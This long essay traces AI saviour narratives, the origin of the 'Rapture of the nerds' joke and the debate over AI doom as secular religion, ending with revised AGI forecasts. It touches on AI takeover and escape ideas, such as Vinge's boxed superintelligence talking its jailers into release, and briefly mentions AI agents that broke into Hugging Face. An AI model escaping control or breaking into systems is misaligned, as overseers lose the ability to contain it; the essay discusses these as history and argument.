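Preventing a disaster can also involve force. Bostrom imagined a laboratory inventing a machine that could build almost anything atom by atom, including tiny self-copying robots able to destroy all life. If a country refused to control such machines after all attempts at persuasion had failed, he argued, a coalition of states would have to threaten it or even attack it first. He limited this to an extreme case and wanted no more force than necessary. This is still a small band saving the world, though the band is made up of governments, and it raises the problem of who decides that the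 danger is real.

### Stanislav Petrov's night shift

Individuals do sometimes matter enormously. On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces, was the duty officer at the command centre of a satellite system designed to detect American missiles. According to the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*, the Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, and relations with the United States were very bad. The computers reported that one missile was on its way, and later four more. Soviet strategy called for an immediate counter-attack, but Petrov decided the warning was a false alarm.

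Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, writes that Petrov trusted his intuition. That is partly fair, but he later gave good reasons for his judgment. He had learned to expect hundreds of missiles in a real first strike, so five made no sense. He did not entirely trust the satellite system, which was new, and the ground radar had detected nothing. Investigators later found that the system had registered sunlight on high clouds as missiles. Engineers corrected the error by checking the readings against another satellite.

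We can't be sure that Petrov prevented a war. His job was only to report an attack, and someone above him might also have wondered why the Americans were attacking with five missiles. But a wrong report could easily have been disastrous that month, and he deserves most of the credit he gets. His superiors praised him at first and then reprimanded him for not filling in the military diary. He received no reward. Petrov said that honouring him would have meant punishing the influential scientists responsible for the faulty system.

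So heroes can help, although Petrov was very different from John Connor. He acted before any war, inside an institution that had given him a decision to make, and he mostly waited. It was also luck that a sceptical engineer had that shift. Skynet's makers had removed the person between the sensors and the missiles. The useful lesson is to keep someone there, give that person time and a second source of information, and not punish anyone for doubting the computer.

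Stories also have some value because they can move people to act, as *WarGames* moved Reagan, but the results aren't always welcome. The dystopian stories in the experiments made people more willing to justify political violence. Roberts (2026), in *James Cameron Wrote The Greatest Anti-AI Scene In Movie History*, describes a recent screening of *Terminator 2* where the audience went silent while Sarah Connor berated Dyson for his work. Roberts would like the head of every AI company to watch that scene on repeat.

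Dyson may be a better model than either of the Connors. He is a developer who hears that his work is dangerous, believes it, and stops years before the war. But he is convinced by a Terminator cutting the skin off its own arm in his living room, while real developers have to decide on much weaker evidence.

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. Two hobbits have to rouse him before an army cuts down his forest. This is a saviour plot of sorts, but a fairly sensible one, because the hobbits persuade someone large and slow to act rather than defeating the army themselves.

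### The right people and the friendly machine

The people who build AI have saviour plots of their own. In one, superintelligence is coming whatever anyone does and some of those building it are careless, so careful people must build it first. If the technology really can't be stopped, it does matter who builds it. But every team can think of itself as the careful one, and each team that joins the race gives the others a reason to hurry.

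Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy the Race to the Top. As quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he denies that the company aims to finish a safe AI before someone else finishes a dangerous one. He says it tries to prove that a developer can behave responsibly, and relies on competition to spread its practices. For example, he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practices made them choose Anthropic, and he says those companies then become much more interested in those practices.

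Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes at length about AI, likes this trick but not the strategy. He argues that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same. If its safety standards are still "woefully inadequate", as he believes, spreading them does little to make up for that. He also points out that a company in second place could set a good example. That seems right, so setting a good example doesn't justify trying to be in front.

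Torres (2026) argues in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* that AI companies talk about respecting democracy while deploying extremely dangerous technology without the public's consent. John Connor is never elected either, but he leads after most of the people who could have voted have died.

In the other plot, the machine is the saviour. In an early version of this idea, Bostrom argued in 2002 that it would be better to have superintelligence before tiny self-copying robots. He reasoned that we will have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway, and that it could help with the other risks by advising on policy and speeding up defences, while the robots would do little to make superintelligence safer. This argument works only if the dangers of superintelligence stay the same whenever it arrives. If alignment takes decades to solve, a superintelligence that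 arrives early will be more dangerous. Yudkowsky, now among the AI companies' fiercest critics, also once hoped for a rescue of this kind, and in 2000 he co-founded an institute that originally set out to build the machine.

The hope was in the news again in November 2026, when Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity should in many cases hand over authority to superintelligent systems, once this is safe. They compare this to self-driving cars, saying that if the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive less. Mills also described an Anthropic slide from several years earlier, revealed in a lawsuit, that summed up the company's vision of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

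Amodei replied the same day that he did not believe people should surrender their free will to AI and that it was "absurd" to suggest he did. Castro reports that Amodei thinks society should never sacrifice self-determination for efficiency, and that he distinguishes letting an AI govern from letting it carry out a task, such as designing a cancer drug from beginning to end. Axios, which published Mills's article, stood by it. An old slide is weak evidence of what a company believes now. Still, Amodei's distinction may be hard to maintain, because a society that hands over enough tasks one at a time may have little governing left to do.

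The hope extends beyond Anthropic. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes a man who builds AI at one of the big companies and expects it to end in permanent rule by a superintelligence, which Teslo describes as a "(hopefully benevolent) AI God". He did not prefer this outcome, but he thought it better than everyone dying and could see no other. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) gives such expectations their name. Ball, who works for OpenAI, rejects the consensus, which he had described in a lecture at Harvard a few weeks before. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people in the industry share it because they feel it is inevitable, not because they agree it is good.

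Altman has called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea", and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It also says that continuing to build smarter AI is imperative. Amodei accuses unnamed rivals of using phrases like "human control" as positioning while building much the same products as everyone else. He has a point, though Mowshowitz could make a similar criticism of Anthropic.

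The science writer Adam Becker criticises such hopes as a belief in technological salvation. They also require more than the films do. A benevolent superintelligence would be like the reprogrammed Terminator on a vastly larger scale, and its makers would have to get the reprogramming right before it became too powerful to correct. The AI god would also stay in charge, whereas John Connor fights to put people back in charge and the friendly Terminator asks Sarah to lower it into the molten steel.

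## Where "the Rapture for nerds" came from and what it mocked

The hope that a superintelligence will look after us is older than today's AI companies, and science-fiction writers were mocking it by the late 1990s. Their most successful joke, "the Rapture for nerds", became famous through a novel in which the nerds turn out to be right.

### What the joke answered

In March 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave a paper at a NASA-sponsored symposium. The paper, *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), predicts that people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that "the human era will be ended" shortly afterwards. Vinge thought this intelligence might emerge in a single computer, in a network that "wakes up", in people working very closely with computers, or through biological improvements to the brain. He wrote that he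 would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, so the period he gave still has a few years left.

Vinge took the idea of a runaway process from I. J. Good, who had written in the 1960s about an "intelligence explosion" of machines designing better machines. Good expected the first such machine to be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vinge doubted that this condition would be met, because he thought such a machine would no more be our tool than we are the tools of rabbits.

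Much of the essay is gloomy. Vinge wrote that the time after the Singularity could be "pretty bad", with human extinction as one possibility and perhaps not the scariest. He did not think laws could prevent the Singularity, because whoever obeyed them would fall behind. He also did not think people could keep a superintelligence locked up. He argued that a prisoner who thought a million times faster than their jailers would eventually give them "helpful advice" that let the prisoner escape.

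But Vinge also described the best outcome he could think of, in which humans become the superintelligences themselves and immortality is achievable. He pictured a universe "filled with benevolent gods" and said he might wish to become one of them. Even this worried him a little, because a mind that never grew would resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years, and one that kept growing might end up with little feeling for the person it had once been.

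The Extropians, an online group of libertarian techno-optimists in the 1990s, worried less. The Awl's *The Origin of Tech Species* lists the Singularity, immortality and mind-uploading among their special interests, along with "how much the Government sucked". Uploading means scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working model of it on a computer. Supporters of uploading say that if the model thinks and remembers as the person did, the person has moved into the machine, where they can make backups of themselves, think faster and perhaps never die.

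### A communist soldier's insult

Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998) is set in the 24th century, long after the Outwarders left humanity behind by turning themselves into something else. SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* quotes the phrase "the Rapture for nerds" from the book but attributes it only to "a character". In *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (2012), an online discussion, a reader called Jef Poskanzer recalled that the speaker was the heroine, Ellen May Ngwethu. She uses the phrase to mock the Outwarders.

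Ellen May is a leader of the Cassini Division, an elite force that guards humanity. Its forts orbit Jupiter, where the Outwarders' descendants live. According to Margins' *The Cassini Division*, these "godlike beings" have already taken the moon Ganymede apart and opened a wormhole, and nobody knows what else they can do.

She is fighting for a utopia of her own, the Solar Union. In an early review, *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds* (1999), the statistician Cosma Shalizi describes it as a socialist society of thirty billion people based on "crass self-interest". Its philosophy, the true knowledge, holds that might makes right and that people should cooperate because it makes them stronger. In *Response* (2015), MacLeod says that he worked it out in 1997, partly from the writings of egoist philosophers, and that the last part came to him as he paced the quay at South Queensferry.

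Ellen May, who makes the joke about people who expect paradise from technology, lives in a technological paradise herself. In a passage that Shalizi quotes in *Some Paths to the True Knowledge* (2015), she boasts that her society has replaced "piety with immortality". She objects to the Outwarders, not to living forever.

Readers noticed a second irony. In *Which Singularity Don't You Want?*, a post to a Usenet group for science-fiction readers, Sullivan (2005) pointed out that people quote the line but forget that in the book the nerds "had their Rapture" and were conscious, "not zombie programs". Another reader, Peter Tillman, replied that they were conscious and lively until Ellen May killed them. She does this by bombarding them with comets.

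In a review of the novel, Shalizi admits to having "no idea" whether Ellen May is the saviour of the human race, the biggest mass murderer in history, or both. When Mary-Lou Smith asks her why more powerful and intelligent beings should be worse than people rather than better, Ellen May can only answer that "good means good for us". Shalizi thinks she loses the argument unless she can destroy the other side, which would leave nobody to cooperate with or to fear. Tillman wondered why such advanced beings would leave themselves open to such a crude attack, and Sullivan agreed that it wasn't very likely. Like Skynet, these beings have to fight badly for the human side to win.

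All this makes it hard to read the line as MacLeod's own view of the Singularity, since the speaker is a soldier expressing contempt for an enemy she would rather not see as people.

### Who said it first

The Los Angeles Review of Books states that MacLeod used the phrase first, in this novel. But in the 2012 discussion Charles Stross, a fellow science-fiction writer and a friend of MacLeod's, wrote that "Ken says he acquired" it elsewhere, though Stross couldn't remember where. The novel is therefore the earliest use identified in these accounts, but MacLeod may have made the joke famous without inventing it. The wording has also changed, from "the Rapture for nerds" to the now more common "the Rapture of the nerds".

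Stross did a lot to spread it. With Cory Doctorow, a Canadian-British novelist and activist, he wrote two comic novellas about a world that most of humanity has left for a computer "cloud". In the second, listed on Doctorow's website under *Argosy Magazine (with Charlie Stross)* (2004), this departure is called the "Geek Rapture". The Americans left behind are fervently religious. They are delighted, because they have plenty of guns and things to rail against, and have waited all their lives to pick up a megaphone and send crews to dig tinned food out of the ruins.

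By 2008 engineers had picked up the joke. That June *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of a large professional association for electrical engineers, opened its special issue on the Singularity with an essay titled "Waiting for the Rapture". At about the same time, Stross complained that other writers had turned Vinge's idea into magic dust that could do anything, and that it had become a stand-in for MacLeod's nerd Rapture.

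In 2012 Stross and Doctorow combined their novellas with new material and published the result as *The Rapture of the Nerds*, a title they say they "nicked" from MacLeod. Its hero, Huw Jones, is a Welsh potter who hates technology and whose parents have ascended to the cloud. He eventually testifies before a galactic tribunal that is deciding whether to eliminate everyone who still has a body. The *Los Angeles Review of Books* found the book very funny but rather thin.

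Doctorow and Stross laughed at the Singularity but didn't despise it. Doctorow described their attitude as "measured ambivalence" and found parts of the Singularity story as exciting as its promoters do. Stross called himself "a skeptic, not a hater" and said that if everybody uploaded to "AI heaven" the next day, he would think it "kind of cool".

### How the satire works

The joke takes very little explaining to anyone who knows what the Rapture is. Each part of the Christian story has a counterpart in the hopes for uploading:

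| | The Rapture | Uploading |
|---|---|---|
| Ascent | Believers rise to meet Christ in the clouds | Minds leave their brains for a computer |
| The elect | The faithful | People who keep up with technology and live to see it |
| A new body | One that cannot decay | Software, or a robot, with backups |
| Eternal life | With God | For as long as the computers run |
| Those left behind | Unbelievers | People who refuse or miss their chance |

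Even the speed of the change can match. Paul promised the Corinthians that believers would be changed "in the twinkling of an eye", and Vinge wrote that the old rules might disappear "in the blink of an eye".

In *Thought Experiments*, a 2005 interview with the inventor Ray Kurzweil for the magazine *Asimov's Science Fiction*, Doctorow made the comparison explicit. He wrote that if you are pure and live right, you will live to see a moment when your flesh sloughs away and your consciousness ascends to an immortal state. The part about living right was only a slight exaggeration, because Kurzweil had just published one book about the coming Singularity and another, written with a doctor, on how baby boomers could stay alive until technology made them immortal. Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, observed that people who predict a utopia always predict that it will arrive before they die.

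The word "nerds" adds a social insult. io9's *Kiss My Singularity, Says Author Rudy Rucker* quotes the novelist, who explained it as an accusation that "maladjusted loser posthumanists" worship the Singularity because they don't fit into the world as it is. On this view, fundamentalist outsiders hope for the End Times for the same reason, since the Rapture gives the last people picked for the football team a chance to be picked first.

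The comparison with the Rapture is weakest at the ascent to heaven. In the Christian story, the believer goes to heaven in person, but an upload is a copy, and the original could wake up after the scan still in the chair. Lebkowsky raised this in the 2012 discussion, arguing that even a faithful copy would not preserve the original. Kurzweil told Doctorow that the particles in our brains are replaced all the time anyway, while the pattern lasts. This helps explain how a person could survive gradual replacement, but two copies of a pattern can exist at once, and it isn't obvious which of them is you.

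Kurzweil was more candid about another difficulty. He had suggested in an earlier book that programmers could evolve a working model of a brain by trying huge numbers of variants and keeping the best. Doctorow asked how a computer would identify the variant most like a conscious mind, or most like a particular person. Kurzweil admitted that this was "a sleight of hand" and said his new book dealt with it better. Questions like Doctorow's are a stronger objection to the hope of uploading than the joke is, because they would matter even if nobody had heard of the Rapture.

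### From mocking hope to mocking fear

MacLeod's phrase mocked people who expected machines to save them from ageing, death and unpopularity, not people who expected machines to kill them.

The label's meaning began to change quite early, partly because of MacLeod. *Macleod's Wake*, a review of his novel *Newton's Wake* (2004), describes a war between Europe and the United States in which American military AIs improve themselves to godlike intelligence within minutes. The survivors, left scrabbling in the ruins, call this the "Hard Rapture". It resembles Skynet's Judgment Day, but it still includes an ascent, because the machines upload many people's minds. One group of survivors wants to get those people back.

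In September 2008 the law professor Richard Dooling published *Rapture for the Geeks*, which also covered the dangers of machines becoming more intelligent than humans. In May 2009 a New Zealand piece, *the rapture of the nerds*, covered Skynet, *The Matrix* and an institute that hoped to build friendly AI before anyone built a hostile one. It correctly explained that the phrase makes fun of "breathless enthusiasm for uploading", but its title applied the phrase to killer machines as well. By 2016 the mockery had shifted to people who feared AI. That year the programmer Maciej Cegłowski gave a talk against the fear of superintelligence, calling it a form of religion and repeating another nickname for the Singularity, the "nerd Apocalypse".

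Most of the joke doesn't fit a warning that AI may kill everyone. Such a warning includes no ascent, new body or eternal life, and no elect, since those who saw the disaster coming die with everybody else. In the original joke, people believe in the Singularity because they would love it to be true. That explanation doesn't work for extinction, which hardly anyone wants. A person might enjoy being one of the few who know about it, but that is a different accusation and needs its own evidence. Someone who expects the Rapture also has no reason to delay it, while people who warn of an AI catastrophe ask governments for tests, treaties and pauses.

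The fear also requires much less technology than the hope. Sullivan's post distinguished several things that people call the Singularity. The most extreme is the "Technorapture", in which everyone on Earth is uploaded within hours and perhaps vanishes from the physical universe. Sullivan thought it reasonable to doubt both this and the microscopic machines it would require. The most basic is only the idea that minds able to improve their own intelligence would do so faster and faster. Someone can worry about that and still think uploading is impossible. The gradual disempowerment described by Kulveit and colleagues doesn't even require this acceleration.

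Critics have a reason to aim the joke at both groups, because they were often the same people. The Effective Altruism Forum post *a double feature on the extropians* names Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom among the prominent Extropians. Its writer went through the group's archives and was repeatedly surprised by how much of today's debate about AI and existential risk was already there. Émile Torres told Mindplex, an online magazine, that existential risk was "tightly bound up" from the start with transhumanism, the movement for improving human beings through technology. Torres says the term originally meant anything that might prevent a posthuman civilisation. This is a rather free paraphrase, because Bostrom's 2002 definition also covers the destruction of intelligent life that originated on Earth, which matters even to people who never want to be posthuman.

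The fiction also mixed hope and fear. Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) is one of the best-known Singularity novels. Posting online as cstross in 2026, Stross asked people not to believe anyone who calls it optimistic about technology, pointing out that by the end of the book "our entire species is extinct".

The joke therefore still works against someone who expects either eternal life or extinction, with little in between, and who talks excitedly about eternal life, but it works less well against someone who only wants to avoid being killed.

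### What the nerds said back

*Will the “Geek Rapture” Nonsense Ever Stop?* (2011), by Singularity Utopia, a pseudonymous writer on the Singularity Weblog, was the angriest reply. It responded to an article about the novelist William Gibson, who had used the phrase "Geek Rapture". Singularity Utopia argued that a technological utopia may be heavenly without being heaven, just as a car can be fast like a cheetah without being a cheetah. A heart transplant would once have looked like a miracle, but it is still only surgery.

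This is logically right, since two beliefs can have the same shape even if one is true and the other false. Whether the shape should count for anything is a larger question. But MacLeod's line is a joke, not an attempt at proof. Its point is that the prediction is convenient for those who make it, and the cheetah comparison doesn't address that.

Singularity Utopia also argued that religion means faith in supernatural powers, while the Singularity rests on "confidence in the powers of humans". This difference is real, because engineers can test a brain scanner and abandon the project if it fails, but nobody can test the Second Coming. Still, Singularity Utopia's confidence in humans went well beyond the evidence. The article promised immortality, travel to any planet and free products made at home, and called the ideology "based wholly on logic and rationality".

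Kurzweil gave Doctorow a calmer answer, in which the Singularity would be "gradual, smooth" and people would merge with their technology one harmless improvement at a time, much as word processors replaced typewriters. That would involve no single moment of ascent, so it would resemble the Rapture less. In 2005 he also expected realistic models of every region of the brain within about twenty years, and thought they would help people build better AI. This forecast is specific enough to be proved wrong, which is a strength. Developers have since made very capable AI mostly by training it on text, without first working out how the brain produces intelligence.

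Rucker called the joke "a defensive move" by people who feel that somebody is forcing the Singularity on them. He had once agreed with them. *Accelerando* changed his mind by showing him how many stories the idea made possible, which is a good reason for a novelist to write about the Singularity but doesn't make it more likely to happen.

Stross, by contrast, gave up the Singularity as a way of explaining the world in *dude you broke the future* (2018), because "if it looks like a religion it's probably a religion". His better argument was that he saw little evidence that human-like, self-directed AI was coming. He thought we were getting tools that nobody understands and that are no more like our intelligence "than a Boeing 737 is like a seagull". He may well have been right that AI is unlike human intelligence. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face directed themselves for days, and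 AI could be unlike us and still outperform us, just as a Boeing 737 flies faster than any bird.

As for the other half of the insult, Singularity Utopia denied that too: "I assure you I am not a geek."

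## The case for calling AI doom a secular religion, point by point

Scholars of religion began studying hopes for a Singularity at about the time engineers picked up MacLeod's joke. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) compared popular books on robotics with early Jewish and Christian apocalypses and found three elements in both. The writers feel alienated in the world as it is, they long for a heavenly new one, and they expect to live there in purified bodies. Geraci's main examples are the roboticist Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who see the human body and its limits as the trouble with this world. Their new world is virtual, and people reach it and become immortal by uploading their minds.

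Geraci was writing about people who looked forward to this. Other critics have since extended the comparison to "doomers", a common and often hostile name for people who think AI is likely to destroy humanity. These critics call such beliefs a secular religion, meaning that they have no acknowledged god but function as a religion.

### Describing a likeness and dismissing a danger

Some people make the comparison without meaning it as an insult. Beth Singler studies digital religion at the University of Zurich. The Korea Daily's *AI Doomsday* (2026) reports a debate in which she compared the Rapture, where God lifts the chosen out of the world, with the Singularity, where a superintelligence does it. She said the issue was how we describe the risks, not whether AI is dangerous. In earlier work she had argued that prophecies of doom always criticised how people were living at the time, as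 well as forecasting the future. Stephen Croft, a former Bishop of Oxford, worried more about the danger itself. He said that politicians had failed to take warnings about AI seriously for a decade, and that nobody should dismiss those warnings as a modern myth.

Suzanne van Geuns, another scholar of religion, argues in *The Immanent Frame* that "secular religion" is "not a gotcha but a guidepost" that helps scholars see where to look when people expect miracles from a coming age. Geraci's position is harder to classify. In *Engineering Prophecies*, he goes beyond describing the religious connections and says they "call into question the likelihood of transcendent machines".

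Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru do mean the comparison as an accusation. In 2023 they introduced the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements that, they say, drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can match people at nearly all mental work. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* goes through the seven:

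- transhumanism, which aims to overcome the limits of the human body and lifespan through technology
- extropianism, the techno-optimism of the 1990s group that included the young Yudkowsky and Bostrom
- singularitarianism, the belief that the Singularity is a good thing and that people should help it happen
- cosmism, which expects humans to merge with their technology
- rationalism, the community around LessWrong, a web forum that Yudkowsky founded in 2009 to help people reason better
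- effective altruism, which applies a similar approach to ethics and charity
- longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority

*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, introduces the paper in which she and Torres trace the goal of AGI back to eugenics. Torres thinks the bundle is a secular religion that includes both the doomers and their opponents, the accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible with little regulation. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, agrees, and told Religion News Service that this religion has more influence than most others today.

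According to *The Grim Satisfaction of AI Doomsaying* (Johnson, 2026), the science writer Adam Becker thinks people who predict that superintelligence will destroy us serve the same interests as those who promise that it will solve all our problems. Russell Johnson, who teaches religious studies at the University of Chicago, largely agrees. He recommends focusing on what AI already does to jobs, information and the environment instead of speculating about superintelligence, which is good advice if the danger from superintelligence is small or distant.

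### A coming end

In Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology*, Torres argues that Silicon Valley has an eschatology, a doctrine about the end of the world, in which digital beings will soon replace biological ones whether we like it or not. Torres quotes the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who thinks "succession to AI is inevitable" and that we should embrace it, and Google's co-founder Larry Page, who has called digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. This sounds like Revelation, where the end comes on schedule and the faithful welcome it, although Sutton and Page aren't doomers.

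Torres also quotes Bostrom's conjecture that people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology makes possible. Bostrom makes this conditional, if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", so he allows that development could stop, even if he thought that unlikely. Yudkowsky wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence by law, so he must think they can.

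Johnson sees this "if" as another similarity. In religious apocalypses, some people will be spared if they are faithful, and in AI doom, some will be spared if developers solve alignment. But in Darby's system, faith removes the believer from a disaster that still happens to everyone else. Alignment, or a treaty against superintelligence, would prevent the disaster for everyone, including people who had never heard of it.

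People who campaign against superintelligence are more like the biblical prophet Jonah, whom Johnson mentions, than like the author of Revelation. Jonah tells the people of Nineveh that their city will be overthrown in forty days. They repent, and God spares them. Jonah is furious at this, but the campaigners want their warning to prevent the disaster it predicts.

Expecting a catastrophe isn't unique to religion. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay on the danger of religious narratives distorting estimates of AI risk, compares AI researchers with both evangelical Christians and climate scientists.

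### A godlike being

At least one person has founded a church for AI. Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer who made a fortune from self-driving cars, registered Way of the Future with the American tax authorities. Its purpose was to worship "a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". Epstein recounts in *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* that Levandowski closed the church in 2021, gave its remaining money, over $172,000, to a civil rights fund, and announced a revival in 2023 with "a couple thousand people". This is a religion, at least on paper, but a very small one.

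The more influential evidence is the way executives talk. Altman has described the goal as "magic intelligence in the sky", and Elon Musk has spoken of a "digital god". They may only mean that it would be very powerful. Levandowski made the same argument to *Wired*, asking what else you would call something a billion times smarter than the smartest human. It could also be called dangerous. Doomers believe it would be powerful, but they don't worship it and hope that nobody builds it. If their superintelligence has a counterpart in Revelation, it is probably the Beast, although the Beast is defeated and doomers fear that superintelligence would not be.

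Epstein's other example is Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment that a LessWrong user called Roko posted in 2010. Roko imagined a benevolent superintelligence that wants to exist as soon as possible so that it can help more people. To motivate us in advance, it would torture everyone who knew that it might exist and did not help to build it. By this reasoning, hearing the argument puts you at risk, so it is named after the basilisk, a mythical creature that kills with a look. Epstein calls this "AI hell", and it resembles the old argument that you should believe in God in case hell is real.

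It's an odd doctrine for doomers, though, because it implies that people should build superintelligence as fast as they can. Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, also banned discussion of it, saying that it had harmed some readers psychologically. Some people on the forum were evidently frightened, and that reflects on the forum, but an argument the founder banned isn't a creed. Epstein grants that many people who imagine such gods may not be serious.

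Becker and Johnson make a better argument, that warnings of doom make AI look powerful and therefore worth buying. Johnson quotes the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who write, "Scratch a Doomer and find a Booster." He also describes a Super Bowl advertisement in which Amazon's assistant Alexa+ kills the actor Chris Hemsworth in various ways, which Amazon evidently thought would help sell the product. Johnson compares the effect with that of end-times preaching, which reassures some believers because they are on the side of whoever can cause such destruction.

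The history of the AI companies partly supports this. Altman has said that Yudkowsky was "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it too careless. Fear of superintelligence has therefore helped create two of the companies most likely to build it. But the effects of the warnings are weak evidence of the motives of the people who give them. Someone who wants all such companies to stop is not obviously trying to attract investors to them, and Bender and Hanna accept that some people who sign public warnings are sincere.

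### Salvation and eternal life

The likeness to religion is strongest in the hope of living forever. Torres points out that the TESCREAL movements promise immortality, an end to suffering and a heaven "in the literal heavens", meaning space. They also offer a resurrection, in which people who die too early have their bodies frozen until technology can revive them. In 2018 Altman and 24 others signed up for brain preservation with the company Nectome, and he said he assumed his brain would be uploaded.

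Some believers accept the comparison. Lincoln Cannon, a leading Mormon transhumanist, told Epstein that the Christian resurrection of the dead and the Singularity are "the same thing" in his mind. When Epstein compared him with Kurzweil, Cannon said they differ because Kurzweil would say that God doesn't exist yet.

How much of this applies to the fear of AI depends on what the fearful person hopes for:

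| Geraci's element | Moravec and Kurzweil | Yudkowsky | Someone who only fears a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alienation in this world | Frustrated by the limits of the body | Fiercely opposed to death | Mostly wants this world to continue |
| A heavenly new world | Expected | Possible one day, but not if people build superintelligence now | None |
| New bodies | Minds in machines | Welcome in principle | None |

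Yudkowsky's view fits most of the pattern, but catastrophe has the opposite role in it. In Revelation, God destroys the old world to make room for the new one, whereas Yudkowsky thinks the destruction of humanity would make a good future impossible.

Torres thinks this gives Yudkowsky too much credit. In a podcast interview that Torres quotes, Yudkowsky said that if sacrificing all of humanity were the only reliable way to create superintelligences that care about each other and have fun, he would "ultimately make that trade-off". He added that this isn't the choice we face. Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer, objected to the charge that Yudkowsky favours extinction, calling him "one of the most profoundly anti-death people I have ever met". Brennan thinks Torres counts uploading as extinction only because Torres doesn't believe an upload is the same person. That is a fair answer about uploading,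 but it doesn't address Yudkowsky's hypothetical, in which humanity actually dies.

People in the last column have none of Geraci's three elements. Singler says that talk about AI goes beyond destruction to a new world afterward. That is true of much of it, but the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe leads to no such world. A person can fear that loss without wanting to live forever or liking computers.

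Torres believes that any attempt to realise the TESCREAL utopia will end in human extinction, and that even the best outcome of the race to AGI would leave our species "sidelined, marginalized, disempowered and eliminated". Few forecasts on LessWrong are gloomier. Torres could reply that this forecast isn't religious because it doesn't include a heaven, but the same defence would then be open to every other doomer who doesn't expect one.

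### Prophets and founding texts

Epstein calls Yudkowsky "a kind of prophetic hero" for several groups of rationalists, and van Geuns reads the manifesto of the investor Marc Andreessen, which repeatedly begins sentences with "we believe", as a creed. Geraci treats books by Moravec and Kurzweil as the movement's main texts. The resemblances are real. A newcomer to the rationalist community will hear Yudkowsky's name very soon and may receive a reading list.

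But Darwin, Marx and Freud also had devoted followers and important books. It matters more whether followers may disagree with the founder, and Yudkowsky's often do. Altman credits him with getting many people interested in AGI, yet has spent years building what Yudkowsky says nobody should build.

Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, describes an expression common among rationalists and effective altruists, "getting off the crazy train", which means following a chain of strange arguments only until it reaches a conclusion you can't accept. People stop at different points. Some accept the argument about AI but reject longtermist views about population. Some work on preventing engineered pandemics and give a fifth of their salaries to buy malaria nets. Brennan admits that nobody has a good rule for choosing where to stop and that people get uncomfortable when asked. The practice is intellectually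 untidy, but it doesn't look much like obedience to scripture.

Readers don't always take the intended lesson from a text, either. Johnson recalls an Arthur C. Clarke story in which the telephone network becomes conscious and humanity dies out. Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, named the story as an inspiration.

### Dates that move

Preachers who predict a date for the end of the world usually have to revise it. In the 1840s the American Baptist William Miller expected Christ's return by March 1844. When that month passed, his followers settled on 22 October. People who expect superintelligence also predict dates and later revise them. Singler and Watts (2024), in *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence*, observe that the goal of human-level AI "always seems to be in the future", and suggest viewing AI as a millenarian project, one that looks forward to a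 transformed age.

The best test is a forecast with a year in its name. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, told a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research and reaches superintelligence during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their medians, the dates by which they thought it as likely as not, were somewhat later. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project have revised their forecasts several times since:

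| When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2027 the most likely year, medians somewhat later |
| December 2025 | AI replaces a leading company's programmers | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo), early 2032 (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | The same | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| August 2026 | The same | Slightly earlier again |
| November 2026 | AI replaces a leading company's researchers | Probably during 2027 |

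The milestones in the table differ, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, but the forecasts clearly moved later and then earlier. The move to later dates drew the mocking headlines. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* makes Kokotajlo sound like Miller in March 1844, although the article says that the new forecast contained no date for the destruction of humanity. Kokotajlo said he made the change because things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the scenario.

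Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on the things the group could measure had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. By April the group had shortened its forecasts. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the main reason was that the length of the programming tasks AI could complete was doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half as the group had previously assumed.

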